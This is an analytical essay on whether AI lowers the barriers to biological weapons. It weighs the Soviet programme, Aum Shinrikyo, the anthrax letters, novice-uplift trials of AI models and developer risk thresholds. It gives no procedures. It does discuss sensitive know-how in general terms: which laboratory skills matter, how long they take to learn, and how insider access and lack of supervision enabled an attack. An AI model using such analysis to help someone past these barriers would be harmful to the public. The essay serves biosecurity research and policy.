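Evidence for a minimum size would have to come from the few smaller programmes that failed. Iraq's programme involved about a hundred people and never produced a working weapon. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes that failure to several causes, including violent political interference and staff who lacked the right expertise, so we cannot conclude from it that a hundred people were too few.

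The range of skills needed across the different stages may be a better guide than the number of staff to how difficult the work would be for a small group. Such a group would still need these skills if it produced less, though it might manage without some of them if it accepted a cruder result. The Soviet case cannot show how much cruder or how deadly that result would be, because no Soviet institute was trying to find out.

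The difficulty of transfer is more likely to apply to small groups. In its strongest form, the argument is that people at Stepnogorsk and Vector had proper facilities, samples, and instructions from colleagues who had already solved the problem, and could send for those colleagues when they got stuck. If they still needed years, a terrorist cell of a few amateurs with the same documents and nobody to call would surely do worse. Ouagrham-Gormley also claims in the 2012 article that bad organisation and secrecy held back smaller programmes, including Aum's, in the same way as the large ones.

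However, the three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk were probably spent partly on problems of industrial production, which a small group would not have, and partly on problems that everybody has when repeating another laboratory's work. The published accounts do not separate the two. A small group would also have one advantage over Biopreparat, because its members could all talk to one another, though not to outside experts.

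The evidence that small terrorist groups face the same constraints is also thin. Aum is the only such group in the book, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the reviewers that it operated more like a state than most terrorists do, with plenty of resources and a stable base. She expected that groups at war or on the run would have problems she had not studied. Those problems would probably make the work harder, which supports the barrier reading, but her cases do not show this. Hymans went further and called the lone terrorist with a real weapon of mass destruction in his basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy", a claim that the Soviet history could not establish.

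The idea of tacit knowledge has a similar problem. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a paper on science studies and public policy, argues that existing ideas about such knowledge are not good enough for assessing the threat or designing policy against it. The Soviet transfers support that argument, because they show that skilled staff with good documents can be stuck for years, but not which missing skills mattered most or how long a different team would have taken to acquire them.

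Montgomery wondered whether it might be better to let hostile governments and groups waste their efforts on weapons that would not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose research had shown how hard such weapons are to make, disagreed strongly. She replied that what cannot be done in one setting may be possible in another, and that leaving these governments and groups alone would give them the stability they need to learn. Her evidence is about people who had to learn skills from others. A group with a member who already had those skills would not have to wait for a visiting team to teach them.

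## What the anthrax letters show about a trained insider

The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on someone who already had the skills that Aum lacked and that the staff at Stepnogorsk took years to learn. On the warning reading, a rich cult with many members failed to hurt anyone with germs, while one skilled person apparently killed five people in a few weeks. If skill made the difference, anything that spreads skill, including AI, also spreads the danger. On the barrier reading, the attack took a scientist who had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines and had the use of an army laboratory, and it still killed only five people.

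Both arguments depend on the FBI being right that Bruce Ivins sent the letters. If he did not, nobody knows whether one person or several sent them, or whether any sender had a career in science.

### The case against Ivins

The letters went out in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. Investigators recovered four and believe at least one more reached a tabloid publisher in Florida. The bacteria all belonged to a strain that scientists had found in nature only once, in Texas in 1981, and that laboratories had shared since. The FBI therefore looked for someone connected to a laboratory. It identified 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad that held the strain, and investigated more than 1,000 people.

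The best-known early suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Fort Detrick until 1999. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), eight people gave the FBI his name in the first four months. He had commissioned a report on an anthrax attack by post, and two days before each mailing he had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax. Both had innocent explanations, since people in biodefence commonly wrote such scenarios for training and he had a persistent infection. The FBI eventually cleared him, and he won a large settlement from the government. His experience is a reason for caution about the evidence against Ivins, some of which is similar.

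In 2007 the FBI concluded from genetic tests that the bacteria in the letters came from a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. Investigators then ruled out everyone else with access to the flask or samples taken from it, and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. They found that he had spent long evenings alone in the laboratory just before each mailing, which he did not do before or afterwards. He told them he went there to escape a difficult home life. On some of those evenings he was also checking mice for a colleague's study, but the Department of Justice argues that this explains only a little of the time.

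Other evidence pointed to Ivins. The sender used a postbox in Princeton, about three hours' drive from Ivins's home and near the office of a student sorority that had obsessed him for decades. Post offices in his area sold envelopes from the same batch as the sender's. Ivins tried to shift the blame to colleagues, and he had a history of serious mental illness. The Department also says he had a motive, because the vaccine programme to which he had devoted his career was failing and the attacks revived it.

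Much of this evidence is weak on its own. Thousands of people could have bought those envelopes, and investigators who read ten years of a troubled man's emails will find strange things in them. The evenings in the laboratory and the link to the flask are stronger evidence, but an innocent anthrax researcher might well have had access to the flask and worked late. Together, the evidence is substantial and makes Ivins a much more likely culprit than anyone else the FBI has named, but there was no confession and no witness.

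When Ivins died, prosecutors were still preparing to ask for permission to seek an indictment, so the Department's account, published in February 2010, is a prosecution case that was never tested in court. It also leaves out some of the evidence, such as grand jury material. Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, maintained in the Associated Press' *FBI's anthrax investigation was flawed* (2014) that there was no evidence that his client carried out the attacks. The Associated Press' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) noted that many of Ivins's colleagues at Fort Detrick have joined the debate over whether he could have made and posted the letters.

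### What the two official reviews found

The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, for the first outside review. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) covers only the laboratory science. The council's committee did not examine the detective work, saw no classified material and gave no view on whether anyone was guilty.

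The committee accepted that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that nobody had genetically engineered it. But it found that the science alone could not establish where the bacteria came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and the Department had overstated how conclusive the link was. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in other stocks, and the FBI had not thoroughly investigated this possibility.

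The committee also found problems with the samples the FBI had collected for comparison. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way, and the committee could not be sure that the collection covered every laboratory with the strain. The Department suspected that Ivins had submitted a misleading sample, but the committee judged the genetic evidence for that weaker than the Department had claimed.

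The second review came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) examined the genetic tests and the statistics. It found that the FBI had no common framework for the four contractors who developed the tests, that one contractor had skipped a stage of checking, and that nobody had worked out how much statistical confidence the results deserved. GAO thought the biggest remaining gap was that researchers did not understand how these mutations arise well enough to know what a match means.

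The *Scientific American* article *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports the audit's finding that one of the genetic tests missed the mutation in 43 per cent of the samples that contained it. The FBI had compared 1,059 usable samples with the letters, and eight had all four of the mutations it was looking for. According to the Department, all eight came from the flask or from material taken from it. If the 43 per cent rate applied to these samples, a true match had at best a 57 per cent chance of being identified, so the FBI may have missed others.

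Some press coverage was harsher than the audit. Scientific American called the FBI's evidence "deeply flawed", but the auditors found that the tests were generally sound and met the FBI's own criteria. They took no position on who sent the letters. Articles about the earlier review make a similar mistake. Homeland Security News Wire's *25 Years After Amerithrax* says the review found the evidence consistent with Ivins's guilt but unable to establish it, but the committee had considered only where the bacteria came from.

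The reviews weaken the case against Ivins without clearing him. Fewer than 1 per cent of the samples matched, so the genetic work was a good reason to investigate the people with access to that flask closely, but not proof. But PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* describes the genetic match as the "smoking gun" in an otherwise circumstantial case. The Department had ruled out everyone else by arguing that the sender must have been one of a small group of people, and that argument is weaker without a conclusive match.

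### The claim that someone had specially treated the bacteria

In late 2001 Peter Jahrling, a scientist at Fort Detrick, said publicly that somebody had "weaponised" the bacteria in the letters. Here the word usually means that the maker has added something to help the material spread. An early military laboratory examination had found an unexpected substance, which seemed to support him.

Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories later looked more closely and found the substance inside the bacterial spores, where it had formed naturally, rather than on the outside, where an additive would be. The FBI concluded that nobody had added anything. Jahrling withdrew his claim in 2008, telling the Los Angeles Times that he had made "an honest mistake". The National Research Council also found no evidence of an additive, though its committee noted that two measurements of the material in one letter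 disagreed and that nobody had given a convincing explanation. (The older description survives, and CNN's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Fast Facts* (2026) still calls the bacteria in one letter "weapons grade".)

The correction matters because people commonly take an additive as a sign of unusual expertise, perhaps from a government weapons programme. If the anthrax had contained one, the letters would have been good evidence for the barrier reading, since the sender would have needed knowledge that few civilian scientists have. Ivins, whose field was vaccines, would also have been a less likely suspect. The Department instead compares the material to what biodefence researchers often use in their ordinary work.

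The word "weaponised" caused some of the confusion. The committee pointed out that anyone who deliberately posts anthrax bacteria has in a sense made a weapon of them. A writer who uses the word this way is correct, but readers may conclude that the sender had the methods of a state programme.

### How much skill the sender needed

The Department of Justice still thought the sender must have had "significant technical skill". It wrote that very few microbiologists were known to have made material of this quality, and that one of them had named about 12 researchers who might be able to. The Department acknowledged that the list was incomplete. One scientist who wasn't on it readily agreed, when investigators asked, that he or she could also have made the material.

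The National Research Council's committee disagreed. It found no scientific basis for estimating the skills involved, because nobody knows what method the sender used, and it thought the work might have taken anywhere from a few days to several months. This seriously weakens the barrier reading, which depends on the work having been beyond most trained people. It also weakens the argument that the letters show the work was easy.

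The barrier reading may also be circular. The Department excluded some people partly because it thought they lacked the ability, which helped to leave Ivins as the only suspect. A writer who cites Ivins's long career as proof that the work takes a career specialist treats the Department's assumption about skill as a finding. If the work was easier than the Department believed, it should not have excluded some of those people for lack of ability, although it also had other reasons for excluding people, such as alibis and working hours.

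Even if Ivins was guilty, the attacks may have required less expertise than he had. To know how much they required, we would need evidence of less skilled people who tried and failed with the same material and equipment, and there are no such people in this case.

### What follows if the FBI was wrong

How much each reading is weakened depends on who the sender really was. Both would be almost unaffected if the sender was another scientist at Fort Detrick or another laboratory with the strain, because that person would also have had training and access. The warning reading would even be slightly stronger, since a capable murderer would have escaped one of the largest investigations in the FBI's history. But the motive the FBI suggested would no longer apply, and nobody would know how experienced the sender was.

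If several people were responsible, the case would no longer support the warning reading's main point, that one skilled person was enough. For example, one person might have supplied the bacteria and another the expertise. The barrier reading would be stronger, because the attack would have required cooperation, which is hard to keep secret.

The barrier reading would be weakened most if the sender was an outsider who had obtained the bacteria, because that person might have had ordinary scientific training and no institutional support. If a government was behind the letters, the case would have little to do with lone attackers or AI, because governments can hire experts and build laboratories.

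Near the end of its work, the committee learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group was said to have had an anthrax programme. Some contained traces of DNA from the strain used in the letters, but the results were inconsistent and there were no living bacteria. The committee recommended a fuller review. The Department reports that its investigators found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters, and al-Qaeda is an unlikely source because, by Leitenberg's account, its staff were unqualified.

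An insider is still by far the most probable source of the letters, because the strain was rare outside laboratories. The evidence that the insider was Ivins, and that he acted alone, is weaker. Writers on AI would do better to say "probably a trained insider" than to treat details of Ivins's life as established facts about the attacker.

### What the sender wanted

The number of deaths in an attack depends on the attacker's aims as well as their abilities. Aum wanted to kill thousands and killed none with its biological weapons, so its failure is evidence about its ability. The letters are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many people the sender wanted to kill.

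The notes give mixed evidence about whether the sender meant to kill. In the first batch, the sender told readers to take penicillin, advice that someone who only wanted to kill would have had no reason to give. The second batch named anthrax, which also gave readers a chance to get treatment, but added "You die now". The sender wrote all the notes to look like the work of Islamist terrorists.

The suggested motive fits an attempt to cause fear rather than mass death. If Ivins wanted to save his vaccine programme, he needed the government to take anthrax seriously, and a few letters to famous people would do that. But this is an inference from a motive that the Department itself inferred. Whoever sent the letters was also willing to risk killing people, since anyone who could make the material would have known it could be fatal.

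None of the five people who died was an addressee of a recovered letter. They were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably came into contact with contaminated mail. The sender may not have foreseen the deaths of the postal workers or the woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 people at risk took preventive antibiotics, though CNN puts the number at more than 32,000, and this may have reduced the number of deaths by preventing some illnesses.

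The death toll of five is not a limit on what a trained insider could do, so it cannot be used that way to support the barrier reading. The warning reading cannot rest on simply assuming a much higher toll either, because making a small amount of dangerous material does not show that someone could make or use it on a larger scale. The Soviet programme's troubles with production are a reason to expect difficulties at that scale.

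The anthrax letters also provide little evidence about pandemics. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so everyone who fell ill had been exposed to the letters, or to places or post they had contaminated. The largest estimates of deaths from AI-assisted attacks assume a contagious disease, which could keep infecting people long after the attacker had stopped. Making or obtaining a contagious pathogen would be a different task from the one the sender completed, and the letters do not show how hard it would be.

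### Training and access

A trained insider has two advantages that are easy to confuse, training and access. Training is the knowledge and skill a scientist gains over years of work. Access is what comes with the job, such as the organism, the equipment, a safe place to work and a good reason for being there. Ivins had both, so his case cannot show which mattered more. Much of the argument about AI depends on separating them, because AI could plausibly provide some of the training but none of the access.

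The FBI's search provides a little evidence about how many more insiders AI could make dangerous. A commercial laboratory in the Midwest had a sample of the material from Ivins's flask, and 42 people had entered the room where the laboratory kept it. Fewer than 20 of them had the scientific ability to work with the bacteria. The rest were administrators, animal handlers, maintenance workers and others. If AI could make up for their lack of training, it might increase the number of dangerous insiders there from fewer than 20 to as many as 42.

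That would be a large proportional increase, but each of those people would still have colleagues. At that laboratory the researchers worked side by side, nobody was alone during normal hours, and the company accounted for every minute because it billed clients for the time. The FBI thought these arrangements made it nearly impossible for anyone there to have prepared the letters. Ivins could work alone at night at Fort Detrick without anyone asking why. If he was guilty, the lack of supervision mattered as much as his expertise, and a chatbot would not have changed that.

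Many biologists, by contrast, have the training to understand much of what Ivins knew but never work in a laboratory that holds dangerous bacteria. The case does not show how many of them could have done what the sender did, because the FBI found no sign that anyone had tried without access. For someone with neither training nor access, AI could at best make up for the missing training, and the letters provide no evidence about how hard it would be to gain access.

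The motive the FBI suggested was also an insider's motive. Only someone with a career in anthrax vaccines would have wanted to rescue an anthrax vaccine programme. Outsiders given laboratory skills would not have that reason to use them and would need another, such as Asahara's.

The letters are therefore most useful as evidence about people who already work with dangerous organisms. They suggest that one such person can probably carry out a deadly attack, that colleagues may not notice the warning signs, and that investigators may need years to find a suspect. AI might make such an insider more capable, as Amodei fears, but Ivins, if he did it, needed no help from AI. Employers and governments can reduce the risk by controlling who has access and who works unsupervised, however AI develops. Applying the case to outsiders would require separate evidence that lack of training was the main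 thing keeping them from an attack, and that they could get the organism and the equipment without an employer.

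## Whether AI can supply the expertise that was missing

People who agree that Aum Shinrikyo lacked expertise can still disagree about whether an AI system would have provided it. The three cases cannot settle this, because nobody in them had such a system. They show at most what was missing, and whether a chatbot makes up for it depends on the chatbot and the person using it. The history does help researchers choose what to test, since the interviews suggest that Endo lacked practice more than information.

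Models now do extremely well on written tests of biology. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Righetti's article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He explains that companies used to take low scores as reassurance, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to make a beginner dangerous. High scores do not prove that a model would do so, since the beginner still has to do the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner 2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Studies that compare people with and without AI come closer to such an estimate, especially when those people work in a laboratory.

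### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey, whose paper RAND published in December 2025, make the main argument that AI can supply the missing expertise. They define tacit knowledge so that anything written down is no longer tacit. They divide the supposedly tacit part of the work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that an AI model can describe each one.

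One argument about whether AI can supply the missing expertise relies mainly on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who made an explosive using information from the internet. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, reports in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that its proponents consider making the explosive more complex than the laboratory techniques scientists use with animal viruses.

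The example shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work alone, but it is weak evidence about biology. Making explosives is chemistry, and Aum's record suggests that skill in chemistry does not carry over to biology, since the cult made sarin but failed with every biological agent it tried. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded. Nobody knows how many people with similar aims gave up or failed, so his success is little help in estimating the odds for others.

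By Turner's account, the man stressed in his notes that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives and keep solving unexpected problems, so he may have acquired tacit knowledge through practice. He also managed without AI. If the internet was already enough for a persistent amateur in 2011, AI would matter mainly by speeding up the work or helping less persistent people.

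As their second piece of evidence, Brent and McKelvey report that three AI models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus in a laboratory. These conversations are evidence of the quality of the text, but they don't show what a beginner could do with it. The first version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), claimed that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. According to RAND's summary, the final version challenges the importance of tacit knowledge, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

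Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, helped to write the virology test on which o3 did so well. He told Transformer that people may call this kind of knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many separate facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold them without that experience. If he is right, some of what experts regard as intuition is a large stock of facts that AI can supply. His explanation fits diagnosing a failed experiment much better than it fits manual skill.

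In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies, in part, that much of what individuals, teams and organisations know is never put into words, as at Stepnogorsk. She adds that living agents are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, which makes skill more important at every stage. The Norwegian case is not evidence against her point about teams and organisations, because the man involved worked alone on something that one person could finish.

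She also argues that, even if everything could be written down, users who start without enough knowledge could not tell whether an AI system's advice was right. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to check it in the laboratory. On this view AI is most useful to experts, who need it least, although she accepts that it may help them diagnose problems.

### Easy skills and hard ones

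Part of the disagreement comes from using the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a SecureBio paper that draws on its team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, sorts these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a whole procedure and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years.

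They think critics who group all of these together make the barrier look higher than it is. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities and colleges awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of these students learned it from teachers, in working laboratories and with no need to hide. The team also judged the learning times rather than measuring them.

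The Soviet evidence is compatible with their scale. Adapting a process, which took Stepnogorsk three years, belongs near the difficult end, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could be right about those skills while SecureBio's scientists are right about the basic ones. The remaining dispute is about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues argue that a dangerous result may not require expert judgement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, but her evidence comes mainly from state programmes. Neither side has tested its claim on a small group, and nobody could do so safely. Researchers can, however, test whether AI helps beginners with the more basic skills.

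### The trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, a randomised trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

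Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no scientific instruction, and could not ask other people for help. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having cut the chance of success by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

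Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore evidence against the very large effects that some people expected, but the trial would probably have missed a moderate one.

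The team later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis it had not planned in advance. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success slightly less likely, but the estimated probability that it helped was about 85 per cent. If AI raised the chance of finishing the core sequence by the same factor of 1.4, the internet group's 6.6 per cent would become only about 9 per cent. The upper end of the range allows for the doubling that Amodei mentioned but not the tripling, though his figures came from different measurements made by Anthropic.

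Some of the detailed results favour AI more clearly. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further through almost every stage of the tasks. The trial ended after eight weeks, and some of that group might have finished with more time. This matters for a group like Aum, which kept trying for years.

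More than half of the internet group, who worked without AI, learned the cell task in a few weeks, and five of them completed the core sequence. Experts had expected the task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. The result counts against the view that beginners cannot acquire laboratory skills without a teacher. It fits the argument that basic skills are a weak barrier, and it also means that AI was not necessary for learning them.

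Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a task may teach manual skill better than text does. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Using the models more did not make people more likely to succeed with cells.

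The trial was easier than real life. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants did each task separately, and some were simpler than in real work, so the 5 to 7 per cent who finished the core sequence had not shown that they could complete a project by themselves. But they were volunteers with little reason to persist beyond their pay and a bonus, while a committed attacker might try much harder.

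### Why the beginners failed, and what newer models might change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn that its results may be a poor guide to the worst that the most advanced systems could do, because models, the tools people build around them and people's skill in using them are all changing. In the AI group, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem.

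How much more newer models would help depends on why people failed. If they failed because their hands and eyes were untrained, better advice would help only a little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice explains more of the failures than the original analysis suggested. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with a planning decision participants could make entirely on a computer.

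Lack of hands-on skill may explain fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 people in the AI group made the right decision and 12 of them, about 21 per cent, finished the task. But the notebooks show that many of the 56 later worked from a wrong plan. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent.

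The 29 may have been more able than the rest. If so, better advice would not have brought everyone else up to their level. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether its members planned better or worse than people using the internet. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with wrong plans might have failed at the practical work anyway.

They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The beginners followed wrong advice without noticing, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley predicted, but this matters less as models make fewer errors. Her point about skills that people learn only by practice is unaffected, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

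*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains in computer-based work. Beginners worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better still without a human partner, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is a reasonable reading, but accuracy on a problem and completion of a laboratory task are different measures, so the fourfold gain is not directly comparable with the trial's 1.4.

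Zhang's results also give reason to expect more from a new laboratory trial, because real projects involve both kinds of work. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, would like one about every six months. He notes that companies launched four leading models during the 2025 trial, which needed four people's full attention for more than a year. He also thinks the trial justified lowering estimates of the risk from the models of the time and gave later studies a baseline for what beginners can do without AI.

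Forecasters did not expect even a much larger effect in the laboratory to raise the overall danger in proportion. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Like Righetti's risk model, their answer assumes that beginners would still face other obstacles. However, the same group had expected the original trial to find much more uplift than it did.

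AI might also make some skills unnecessary instead of teaching them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. Such a laboratory could let people do work they lack the skill to do by hand. But people built the Shanghai laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. Turner points out that the researchers did not test whether beginners could do dangerous work with it. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, so the owner's checks on customers would matter as much as the customers' skill.

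### What the developers say

AI companies have become more worried. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of being able to help beginners cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its June 2026 system card, a safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July it also placed Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It judged that the smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

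The first threshold matters most for the argument about beginners. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, explains that the company treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. This is a precaution that a company can reasonably take before it has proof, and it does not show that such people would succeed. Transformer notes that in February 2026 the company wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

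Whether a model meets the second threshold, CB-2, depends on how Anthropic words it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company documents, reports that the description used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could now help a team with trained staff a great deal and still fall below the threshold. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to involve outside assessors.

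These findings are compatible with the 2025 trial, because they concern newer models and, for Mythos 5, better-equipped users. Transformer also describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models. The models generally made experts faster but confused beginners by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that people with some training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. All of this evidence covers only the stages before any attempt to use a weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path, and that the whole path is very hard to test.

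Hong and colleagues' trial admitted only people with two weeks or less of practical experience in the relevant techniques. It therefore excluded trained scientists like Endo, whom AI might have helped more than it would help a beginner. Righetti wants researchers to start testing how much AI helps experts, but expects such studies to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work would need closer supervision.

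## Selective use, repeated errors and motivated reading

Trials with volunteers measure how much AI helps a beginner, but not what a group like Aum Shinrikyo would do with that help. Writers on both sides therefore keep returning to the history, and they misuse it in three ways. Some cherry-pick the cases that suit their conclusion, and some cherry-pick the convenient facts within a case. Others repeat a false claim, usually because they trusted an earlier writer. People can cherry-pick without noticing it, and an unbiased writer can repeat an error.

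### Choosing the cases

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, argues that AI is eroding the barriers to biological weapons. The post, *my best 11,600-word guess*, sorts seven attacks and plots by "rogue actors" into three successes and four failures. One of the successes is a German agent who infected horses and mules bound for the Allies in the First World War, but he worked with the German general staff and so was hardly a rogue actor. The list also omits al-Qaeda's failed project in Afghanistan, which Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, ranks with the anthrax letters as the most significant episode on record. Removing the agent and adding al-Qaeda would cut the successes from three in seven to two in seven. With so few cases, one or two choices about what to include can change a reader's impression.

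Leitenberg lists only four cases: the Rajneesh cult, Aum, al-Qaeda and the letters. He leaves out people who made ricin, a plant poison, because that work involves no living organism. The forum post includes two ricin plots and cites them as proof that non-experts can already make some biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention covers natural poisons as well as germs, so both choices are defensible. But the ricin plots are poor evidence about whether an amateur could work with a living organism, which is what matters for an epidemic.

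Writers sometimes omit cases that would help their argument. In a footnote, Olvera names the anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s and gives examples of others that killed nobody. She leaves out Aum, although its biological failures would have supported her argument that bioweapons work is hard. She was probably being brief, as she discusses the cult at length in her next article.

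The explosives case in Brent and McKelvey's paper, which uses chemistry to argue about biology, is a clearer example of selection. Bleek mentions that the Norwegian bomb-maker, Anders Breivik, also recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, and that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. A sceptic who cited this as a biological failure by a proven amateur chemist would be just as selective, because nobody has shown that he tried to obtain any.

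### Choosing facts within a case

Aum is the easiest case to describe selectively, because it killed people with a chemical and failed with germs. Amodei's list of skilled attackers gives the death toll from the cult's Tokyo subway attack. He says the attack did not use a contagious agent, but he mentions the cult's failed attempts to make biological weapons only in a footnote.

In his 2018 review, Leitenberg plays down Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks. He writes that Asahara's vision "fortunately resulted in no more than the deaths of a dozen" people in the subway. He leaves out the seven people who died in Matsumoto, about a third of the deaths in the two attacks.

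People mixed up chemical and biological weapons from the start. According to a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, widespread American concern about bioterrorism began in 1995, after Aum Shinrikyo released sarin and investigators then discovered its earlier attempts with biological weapons. The discovery was a reasonable cause for concern, but the deaths that made it frightening came from sarin, which the cult's chemist had the training to make.

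Writers can also reach opposite conclusions by defining success differently. The forum post presents Japan's Unit 731, which attacked Chinese civilians with disease in the 1930s and 1940s, as proof that biological weapons could work on a massive scale, and cites estimates of tens of thousands of deaths or more. Leitenberg, in *Biological Weapons* (2011), calls the same programme a failure with no military consequences. Both claims could be true, because the post is about deaths and Leitenberg is writing about the effect on the war. The number of deaths is more relevant to the risk of terrorism, although Unit 731 had the support of an army, which no terrorist group would have.

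The table condenses the descriptions that each side tends to prefer. Most of the statements are accurate as far as they go.

| Case | Barrier reading | What it omits | Warning reading | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A rich cult with trained scientists attacked with germs and toxins and hurt nobody. | Its chief biologist had trained in the wrong field, and its chemical attacks killed people. | A cult that wanted mass death killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway. | Those deaths came from sarin, and every biological attack failed. |
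| Biopreparat | Even a superpower needed tens of thousands of staff and many years. | Secrecy and bad management caused some of the delay, and an army wants more from a weapon than a terrorist might. | A secret programme made deadly weapons, and its scientists later needed money. | A state paid for and protected the work, and there is no known case of its staff helping terrorists. |
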